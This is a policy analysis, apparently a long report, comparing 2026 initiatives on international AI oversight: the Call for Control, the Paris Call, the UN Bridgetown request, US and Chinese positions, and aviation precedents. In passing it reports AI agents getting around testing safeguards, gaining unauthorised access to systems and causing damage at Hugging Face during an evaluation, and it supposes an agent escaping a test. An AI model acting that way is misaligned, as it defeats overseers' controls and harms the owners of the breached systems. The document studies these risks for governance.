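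The first session is weak evidence about what the second could produce. The Assembly asked for a discussion and a summary in 2026 and got both, but for 2027 it has asked governments to agree. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* argues that many multilateral processes stall after vague commitments, whereas this one has explicit mandates, timelines and outputs. A timeline can force governments to produce a document, but the document may still be vague. A common understanding that "AI should be safe" would satisfy the resolution even if it didn't name the tests for safety.

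Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, suggested in Geneva that governments could seek universal agreement and still act faster. She said that groups of states from different regions had often moved first on climate and human rights, and that they did not have to wait for all 193 members to agree on a structure for AI. She gave the example of the chatbot Grok, which people had used to undress women and girls in photographs. She said the feature was disabled soon after India objected. Few of the countries that Guterres counted as newcomers have a large enough market to get that result alone.

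## The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call

When Guterres made his request in Bridgetown, two groups of governments had already moved ahead of the full UN membership, much as Baerbock suggested. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which AI companies also signed. Both are short, voluntary statements without deadlines, and together they touch on most of what Guterres asked for.

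### What the Call for Control asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent events as a reason to act, stating that capable AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders who issued it probably had the Hugging Face incident in mind, since the Scientific Panel released its brief on that incident the same day.

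The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access to assess risks. How much access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator is testing, and could range from a version of the model without safeguards to its internal workings. Because the wording ties access to the evaluator's task, an ordinary customer account would not be enough. But the leaders did not say who would settle a dispute over how much access is sufficient.

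"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a company that requires its staff to test every model can drop that rule when a rival is about to release something better. Testing becomes mandatory in the usual sense only when a government passes a law, and the signatories did not promise one.

Tests before deployment would also miss some of the danger that prompted the Call, because OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face during an evaluation. A developer would need precautions for the evaluation and for any use of the model inside the company.

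The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, but did not define "serious". They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".

In their most ambitious request, the leaders asked the UN's member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. For example, states might agree that a model crosses a threshold if it can attack a power grid without human help. If a national institute found this ability in a new model, the international institution would help others confirm the result and call governments together. Governments could then warn grid operators, press the developer to delay the release,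 or take no action.

Guterres's six elements include no comparable emergency meeting. Such a meeting could come too late, since governments may need days to gather and a developer could release the model in the meantime. The leaders also left the thresholds open, so someone would still have to set them. An institution that only enables verification might write inspection methods and train inspectors without inspecting anyone. The leaders asked states to explore the idea, so a government that studied and rejected it would have met the request.

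### Who signed the Call for Control

Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the Call at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, so one more had probably joined. According to Gill's figures in Global Issues, 32 states and the Commission supported the Call by 20 November.

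Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed in September. The absence of the first two matters most, because the signatories have little direct authority over American and Chinese developers. Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The UN's report of Gill's briefing does not name the later signatories, so some of the other absentees may have joined since. The United States and China probably have not, because the news would have been widely reported.

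### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron launched the Paris Call at a meeting with a different mix of participants. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and the heads of seven AI companies. Macron wrote afterwards that everyone had committed to improving independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers take responsibility. That overstates the result, since the United States took part but did not sign, and the signatories hedged several of their promises.

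The full text of the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The commitment on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first condition is reasonable, because a program that retouches photographs needs less scrutiny than a model that can find security flaws. Under existing practice, however, developers largely decide who tests their models and what the testers see, so the second condition could let a company sign the Paris Call without changing its outside testing.

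In a firmer passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The value of this promise depends on the national standards, since a company has nothing to comply with where a government has neither set nor recognised any. A small state could, however, recognise a larger country's standards without writing its own.

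The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents essential but do not promise to build one. They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration does not require companies to report anything, but it outlines what a reporting scheme could cover: serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. The last category would include many of the near misses that Guterres wants countries to learn from.

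Some of the less noticed promises are easier to check. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use, where the Call for Control has a gap. Governments commit to confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An employee may be the only person willing to reveal an incident the company would rather hide.

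The governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. This comes close to Mottley's demand that a lab pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, although one bank's losses might not count as large-scale. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a downloadable model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they do not say what they will do about it. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, publish downloadable models.

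The published versions of the Paris Call differ slightly. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent results. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. Canada probably posted an earlier draft. The addition has little practical effect, because none of the commitments that follow explains who would verify what.

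### How many have signed the Paris Call

The published counts differ mainly because the declaration stayed open after the meeting. The first list, on the Canadian prime minister's website, named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. Most later counts leave out the civil society organisations.

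The Dutch list of 10 November added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the number of countries to nine. The leaders of all three had attended the meeting, so these countries may have taken a few hours longer to approve the text. The list omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Sakana took part in the meeting, and it is unclear whether it withdrew or a clerk left it out.

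On 20 November, Gill counted 17 states and ten developers. The ten could be the original companies, or the nine on the Dutch list and a newcomer. By the day of the Bridgetown summit, three days later, the count was 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders. Most likely one more country and one more company had joined, although more than one leader can sign from the same state. For example, Finland's president and prime minister both signed the Call for Control.

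Which companies signed matters more than how many. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models, but Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters and Black Forest Labs specialises in images. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Google, Meta and China had not signed. A signature from Google would do much more for safety than a tenth or eleventh from a small company.

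### Missing deadlines and risk limits

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc reported. The declaration contains no deadlines and no common risk limits. A common risk limit is a level of danger that everyone agrees is too high, such as a model's ability to give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. Without such a limit, a developer could find that its model has this ability, disclose it as a known risk and release the model anyway.

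The earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies including Google and Meta accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further on this point. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The Paris signatories mention the Seoul commitments as groundwork and do not withdraw them, but they passed up a chance to turn company thresholds into shared ones.

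Common limits are hard to write, so their absence is easier to excuse than the missing deadlines. The Scientific Panel could not say with confidence how much AI raises the risk of biological weapons, and leaders could hardly have settled that at a one-day meeting. But the signatories could have set a date for agreeing on limits, or for publishing the first evaluation results, without knowing what either would be. LawZero and other safety organisations supported the declaration despite its weaknesses, presumably because they saw it as a start. Without dates, nobody can tell whether the signatories are making slow progress or have broken their promise.

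### The three initiatives compared

The Bridgetown request is closer to these two statements than its later date might suggest.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody; leaders ask companies, governments and UN members to act | Signatory governments and companies, by a voluntary promise | Nobody yet; Guterres addressed all 193 member states |
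| What is tested | Frontier models, before deployment | Frontier models, especially for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | "Advanced AI models", not yet defined |
| Who tests | Qualified independent evaluators with sufficient access | Developers, plus independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Independent evaluators, not yet named |
| What triggers action | A planned deployment leads to testing; a crossed capability threshold leads to a meeting of states | Serious incidents and early signs of harm could lead to alerts | Not specified |
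| What happens on failure | Not specified | Developers must be able to shut a model down, but no rule says when | Not specified |

Only the Paris Call includes companies' promises about their own conduct. The Call for Control describes an international institution most clearly. The Bridgetown request is open to every country from the start and has a deadline, which the others lack.

The two earlier initiatives share many of their signatories. Of the six countries that first signed the Paris Call, all but France had already signed the Call for Control. Given that overlap, the two could have had at most 44 states between them on 20 November. At least 149 of the UN's 193 members had signed neither, so merging the two would still leave Guterres with most of his diplomatic work to do.

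The governments concerned describe the initiatives as parts of one effort. The Paris signatories cite the Call for Control by name as groundwork, and the UN took part in the Paris meeting. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne's view that the summit heeded the Call is unsurprising, since Finland helped start it. According to Telecompaper, her ministry said the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with more attention to sharing the benefits evenly. That message is softer than a call for mandatory testing or a new institution. Better evidence that the Call had an effect comes from Mottley, who said participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported.

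The three reinforce one another politically. A government that has signed the Call for Control has already supported outside evaluation, shared incident reports and help for poorer countries, and would find it awkward to oppose them at the UN. The Paris Call also weakens the argument that leading companies will never accept such ideas.

Guterres's proposal and the Paris Call could duplicate each other's technical work. Two weeks before Guterres asked for an AI risk management framework, the Paris signatories committed to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". If both projects go ahead separately, governments could end up with two definitions of a serious incident and two formats for test results. A developer might have to report the same event twice, or choose the easier scheme. Guterres complained in Bridgetown that protections against AI risks remain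 fragmented, allAfrica (2026) reported. A reluctant government could also say that the Paris work already meets his request, although most member states have no part in it.

The obvious solution is to write the test methods once. The Paris signatories want to use existing networks, especially the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government testing institutes. The United States was a founding member in 2024, when the network had a different name, so the network's methods are more likely to reach American developers than a text drafted only at the UN. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. UN members could adopt these methods, add tests in more languages and help countries without evaluators use them. No government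 has publicly committed to this division of labour so far.

### Macron's market condition

None of the three initiatives establishes what happens to a company that fails a test or refuses to take one. Macron's proposal to make acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of sale is a possible answer.

A treaty would not bind a developer in California if the United States stayed out, but other countries could set conditions for access to their markets without US consent. Japan, for example, could pass a law that lets only companies that accept the principles sell AI services to Japanese customers. A Californian developer that chose to do business in Japan would bind itself by giving a Japanese regulator a formal undertaking, and the regulator could fine it or suspend its sales if it broke that undertaking.

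The European Union already uses this method. Its AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. In 2025, Google agreed to sign a voluntary EU code of practice on how to comply and Meta refused, but the Act applies to both. A Paris condition could similarly reach companies that have not signed the declaration.

It could also apply to more than the product on sale, because the company would be accepting principles for all its conduct, and the Paris text covers training and internal use. For example, a developer that wanted to sell one model in Japan would have to be able to shut down another that it had never released.

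The main weakness is that Google could accept the Paris principles and give up little, since "where appropriate" leaves it to judge when outsiders may test its models. A government would have to turn the principles into specific duties to make the condition worth enforcing. For example, it could require a developer to give a named institute access before each major release and to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. Companies would resist those duties much more than they would resist the principles.

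France could not easily impose such a condition alone. The AI Act sets common rules for the EU's single market and largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the sale of AI systems. Macron would have to persuade the Commission and the other member states to change EU law. The Commission has signed the Call for Control but was not on the early lists of Paris signatories. Britain, Canada and Japan have more freedom to act alone, though each has a smaller market than the EU.

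A company may also stay out of a market, at least for a time. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU in 2024, citing European competition rules. If a developer withheld its best model, local customers would also suffer and might press their government to relax its rules. A developer would find it harder to give up several large markets acting together, which is a good reason for the Paris signatories to agree on one set of duties.

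Downloadable models would remain a gap, but a government could narrow it by applying the condition to cloud companies that sell access to these models. That would cover many hospitals and banks, which tend to rent computing power.

World Trade Organization rules favour requirements based on international standards over those a country invents for itself. In a trade dispute, a condition based on a UN text would therefore be easier to defend than one based on a declaration by 17 or 18 states. A government that wants to use Macron's idea thus has a practical reason to support the Bridgetown framework too, even if the framework carried no penalties.

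## The positions of the United States and China

A government can attach conditions to the sale of a foreign model, but it has little power over what the developer does before selling it. That power lies mostly with the United States and China, where companies build nearly all of the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Britain and France are partial exceptions. Google's AI division is based in London, which gives Britain some authority over it, and France has Mistral, whose models have usually trailed the leaders.

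The United States and China could each pass a law requiring developers to admit inspectors or delay a release, but neither has publicly offered to do so under a UN framework.

### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, led the US delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", and added: "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) contrasts this with Guterres's argument at the summit that science-led governance "is not a brake on progress".

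The United States signed the summit statement in New Delhi, having declined to sign the previous year's. It also issued a joint statement with India that promised a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Washington seems willing to sign statements that favour growth, but it objects when an international body might restrict American companies.

The objection has a reasonable basis. A single global overseer could make the same mistake everywhere at once, such as delaying a useful medical system. At the UN, most of the states voting on limits would have no AI industry and bear little of the direct cost. But people in those states are exposed to the risks and cannot vote in US elections.

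Guterres proposed no central authority, and Gill has said that the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation. These points would address much of what Kratsios said, but they may not be enough to satisfy the United States. It voted against even the Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone, so it is unlikely to welcome oversight of its companies.

President Trump also sees AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place". On this view, even a limit that bound both countries equally would be a loss for the United States, which would give up some of its lead.

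### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary safety code, which they called an accord, at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI.

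The accord has four voluntary steps. The companies agreed to implement "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. The remaining step may concern security, since The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

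Enforcement is weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competition gives the companies a reason to expose one another's failures, but they share an interest in avoiding regulation, and a scandal at one makes regulation of all of them more likely. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception, but it seems unlikely to do so while the president praises self-policing.

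Experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. His colleague Robin Jia questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

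The audits also differ from the independent evaluation that Guterres wants. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing whether its model can hack into a bank's computer systems. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and a foreign government would see it only if the company chose to share it.

Even so, the accord gives supporters of the UN framework an argument, because Trump has signed a text that accepts outside checks on AI developers. If UN members asked for similar checks and let each country decide who carries them out, Washington would find it harder to call the result centralised control. However, on the day of the signing, Trump said the government would not support calls for "guardrails", a word Guterres often uses for what he wants.

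### The American response and the bills in Congress

The UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown but did not name them. News reports from the summit mention no American statement, and the US government does not appear to have responded publicly to the proposal by early December. Kratsios's rejection of global governance therefore remains the best evidence of its position.

Congress might create a national AI evaluator with legal powers. Under an international framework, other countries could rely on its findings if the law allowed it to share them. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

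None of the three is law, and a bill would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, which is too late for Guterres's deadline. The Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. The department renamed the centre in June 2025 and also gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

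### What China has proposed

China's official position is much friendlier to the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. It called for risk-based testing and said that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Mottley's condition of sale would fit that principle well. The government also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, presumably with American limits on chip exports in mind.

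China voted for the Scientific Panel but is also building an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi announced the organisation's creation the next day and called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

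By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China, the host country, was the first of them to approve the agreement and that the organisation was not yet fully operational. WAICO is to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. Xi described it as a response to a call from the Global South, according to People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). None of these accounts mentions inspections of developers or common tests for frontier models.

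WAICO therefore overlaps mainly with the last of Guterres's six elements, support for countries that need it. If WAICO offers training and computing power before his proposed $3 billion fund has any money, developing countries will benefit, but they will have less reason to accept common testing at the UN in exchange for support. China could avoid this problem by having WAICO teach whatever testing methods UN members agree on.

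At a government briefing on 3 November, the state planning official Wang Ruomeng said that China wanted every country to develop AI systems suited to its own culture and needs, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CRI. Guterres similarly argued in Bridgetown that no single model fits every country. But a government could use this principle to refuse common baselines, or to keep foreign inspectors away from its companies.

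### How far Chinese support might go

The UN expected Chinese experts in Bridgetown, a term that could include academics as well as officials. Two Xinhua reports on the summit, one in English and one by Tan in Chinese, present Guterres's request without criticism and include no reaction from the Chinese government. Friendly coverage by a state agency suggests that Beijing does not strongly object, but it does not commit China to anything. Like Washington, Beijing does not appear to have answered publicly since.

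China has had to give up little to support the UN so far, because the UN has asked for little. Independent oversight would test that support more. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer chatbots to the public to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Political content is a major focus of these rules. The authorities are independent of the developers, but foreign governments cannot check the authorities' findings, and many would doubt that a state evaluator would publish a result that embarrassed a leading Chinese company.

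China could also gain from common limits, because a rule that slows the strongest models would affect American companies most. This gives the United States a reason to distrust China's support for the limits, although it doesn't make them a bad idea. China could address this distrust by letting foreign evaluators test a Chinese model before its release, on the same terms it wants for American models.

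### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made more progress with each other than either has made with the UN. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI, in exchanges that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called candid and constructive.

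Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

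The two governments' official accounts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said Xi had accepted the new term, but the Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter in a legal text because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a bank is not an "SI incident".

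The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported on 28 September that Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI. Trump was less enthusiastic the next day, saying he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

The next round of US-China AI talks was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover the safety of advanced AI, and said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had said who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the round took place.

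Two days later, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the Chinese, American and Russian leaders. Putin said Russia was ready to work with the other two on AI governance. Guangming Online's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks among the subjects of their joint declaration, but not AI. The leaders reached no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

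These talks could help the UN framework, because other countries could adopt any definition of a serious incident that the United States and China agree on. The talks could also replace the framework if the two governments used their private line as a reason to ignore the UN, and that line would not warn other countries, such as Barbados. The agreement shows that the US government will cooperate on AI risks, even with its main rival, when the arrangement gives no outside body authority over American companies.

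### Whether a framework could work without them

One argument is that the framework would miss the cases that matter most if the United States and China stayed out, because the riskiest systems are often new models that few outsiders have seen. For example, a lab in California might train a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software and use it internally for six months. Even if 150 other countries had adopted the framework, none of their governments could send an inspector, require better security or even learn that the model existed. If thieves stole the model, or an agent escaped from a test, those countries would find out when their banks came under attack.

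Rivalry adds to the problem, because unless both governments took part, nobody could assure a company that its competitors were taking the same precautions. Having only one take part might make things worse. If China joined without the United States, Washington could describe the framework as a Chinese project to slow American companies down.

Supporters of going ahead anyway can make four replies.

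#### Market access

A condition of sale like Macron's could work for a large group of rich markets, but Washington might retaliate. In August 2025, Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The United States has also begun to seek promises in advance. AFP reported that the United States and India pledged in their New Delhi statement to adopt regulatory regimes that promote innovation and investment. That pledge would make it awkward for India to block American models.

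Such a condition is weaker still against Chinese developers, who make many of their strongest models downloadable.

#### Shared evaluation capacity

Participants could pool their experts and test models themselves. They could examine downloadable Chinese models without permission and test commercial American models as customers if the American developers' terms of use allowed it. Developers may also offer better access to evaluators who are useful to them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release by agreement with the companies, so a foreign evaluator does not always need legal power over a developer.

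A company can end such an agreement whenever the results become inconvenient. The pool would also start small. It would still help governments decide what to buy, which is a good reason to build it whether or not the United States and China take part.

#### Common incident reporting

The victim of an attack can report it without help from the attacker's government. If banks in Kenya, Brazil and Barbados reported strange transfers in the same format, investigators could see that one AI agent was responsible, and other banks could protect themselves. Such reporting would cover harm that crosses borders, but not near misses inside a lab, which leave no victim abroad to report them. It may also be hard to prove which model was involved without the developer's records.

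#### Later accession

The participants could agree on rules now and let the United States and China join when their politics change. China and France, for example, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 22 years after it entered into force in 1970. Even a three-year delay would be very long for AI, and the United States and China might demand changes to rules they had not helped write.

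Drafters could make it easier for the United States and China to join by using test methods that evaluators in both countries already accept, and by letting both countries attend technical meetings as observers. A new US president will take office in January 2029 and may have different views. But if either country joins later, that will do nothing about the models companies build before it joins.

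Together, the replies justify starting without the United States and China. The participants would gain safer purchases, better warnings and more experts of their own, but no control over what happens inside the leading labs, and they should not tell their citizens otherwise.

### Where the companies stand

Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk called for slower AI development in September, while Huang and Zuckerberg want to move ahead at full speed, according to the Grenada Chronicle. Both camps signed the accord later that month, so a signature is not evidence of support for a slowdown.

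Companies on both sides of the argument have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race to build data centres, and a company that already has a strong model may benefit if a slowdown makes it harder for others to catch up. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere. OpenAI presumably lost money when it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and Altman said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model".

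Guterres has used the companies' worries to support his case. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that he said nobody could ignore such concerns from people on the front lines of the technology. But an executive can want a slowdown without wanting the UN involved. Companies could agree among themselves to build stronger models more slowly, or Congress could require it. Oversight is a separate matter of who may check a company's work, and it could exist without slowing development.

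In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing of frontier labs and let the government block risky training. An American regulator could do all of that without the UN. At the White House in September, he had said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Altman told the New Delhi summit that the world urgently needed some regulation and that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He was arguing for spreading control more widely, but he did not ask for UN inspectors.

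OpenAI and Anthropic went somewhat further in November by signing the Paris Call, which Google and Meta did not sign at its launch. Opponents of a slowdown might still accept common tests, because using one set of results in many markets would save them time. Huang and Zuckerberg could support Guterres's request for common tests while continuing to oppose a slowdown.

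## How international oversight works in aviation, nuclear energy and medicine

Even if companies accepted common tests, governments would still have to decide who checks the results and what happens after a bad one. Guterres offered aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as precedents in his Security Council speech of 24 November. According to Xinhua, he said they had earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". In aviation, international auditors examine governments. In nuclear energy, international inspectors count uranium and plutonium. In medicine, national regulators judge each product and use one another's work.

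### Aviation: auditing the regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states, created by the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation. It sets standards for matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control. National authorities, rather than ICAO, license airlines and certify aircraft, and ICAO checks whether they are capable of doing so.

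For half a century, ICAO had no system for checking whether states followed its standards. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts that some states complained about this in 1995. ICAO began with voluntary, donor-funded assessments and carried out 67 in two years. They revealed weak oversight around the world, and in 1997 a conference of national aviation chiefs called for mandatory audits, which began in January 1999. Every state had to sign the same memorandum of understanding without changing the wording.

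Auditors work through a list of questions, such as whether the law lets inspectors board aircraft and see records, and whether the authority has enough qualified staff. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. Auditors mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and calculate a score:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

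ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* shows that auditors have covered 187 states since 1999. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions with satisfactory answers, so a state with 480 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions would score 68.6%, about the world average. Among the 159 states with data under the current method, the average rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. ICAO announced in July 2026 that the average had reached 69% in 2025.

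States did best on having an aviation law (78%) and worst on resolving the safety problems they find (57%). Passing a law is evidently easier than making airlines obey it, so an AI framework that only counted new laws would make its members' oversight look better than it is. Repeat audits also matter because scores change. Between audits, a state's score rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15.

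The score measures a government's ability to oversee aviation rather than the safety of its flights. Airlines had four fatal accidents in 38 million flights in 2025. ICAO attributes the long decline in accidents partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other measures, but its figures don't show how much each contributed.

States gradually accepted the publication of their aviation safety audits. At first, ICAO showed the results only to the state it had assessed, and from 1999 it gave all members a summary. Six major fatal accidents occurred in August and September 2005. The following March, aviation chiefs from 153 states agreed to put audit results on a public website (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). AeroSafety World (2008) reported that every member had consented to publication by mid-2008, although some released only a one-page chart. Anyone can now compare countries'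 scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

Member states pay for the audits through ICAO's regular budget, and some also donate money or lend staff. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) lists 114 auditors and warns that retirements and a frozen budget threaten the programme. In 2025 the programme completed 20 activities and postponed seven, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). Auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985. At 20 activities a year, a state would get one about every ten years on average. The programme's new head has suggested exploring time limits for old results.

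ICAO cannot ground an airline, so penalties come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign countries' oversight against ICAO standards, as its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains. The FAA downgraded Thailand in 2015. Thai airlines could not start or expand services to the United States for a decade, even though Thailand had resolved ICAO's main concern by 2017, as Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) reported.

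The European Union bans 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Kyrgyz airlines came off the list only in June 2026, a change that the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) credits to two decades of progress in the country's oversight.

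Macron's proposal to make AI companies accept principles before selling in a market would work similarly. The American example is particularly useful to Guterres because the US government rejects global governance of AI but already enforces a UN agency's standards at its own airports. The comparison fails for downloadable models, which can enter a country without passing through a checkpoint where officials could stop them.

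Aviation also shows the danger of relying on the regulator in the maker's home country. The FAA had left much of the safety checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing itself. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. ICAO audits authorities and does not test aircraft, so it could not have been expected to find the fault. Even if an international body audited American oversight of AI, other countries would still have reason to test American models.

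### Nuclear energy: counting material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether states divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, fit Guterres's phrase about makers less well than oversight in aviation and medicine does. National regulators are responsible for reactor safety, and the IAEA reviews their work only when they invite it to.

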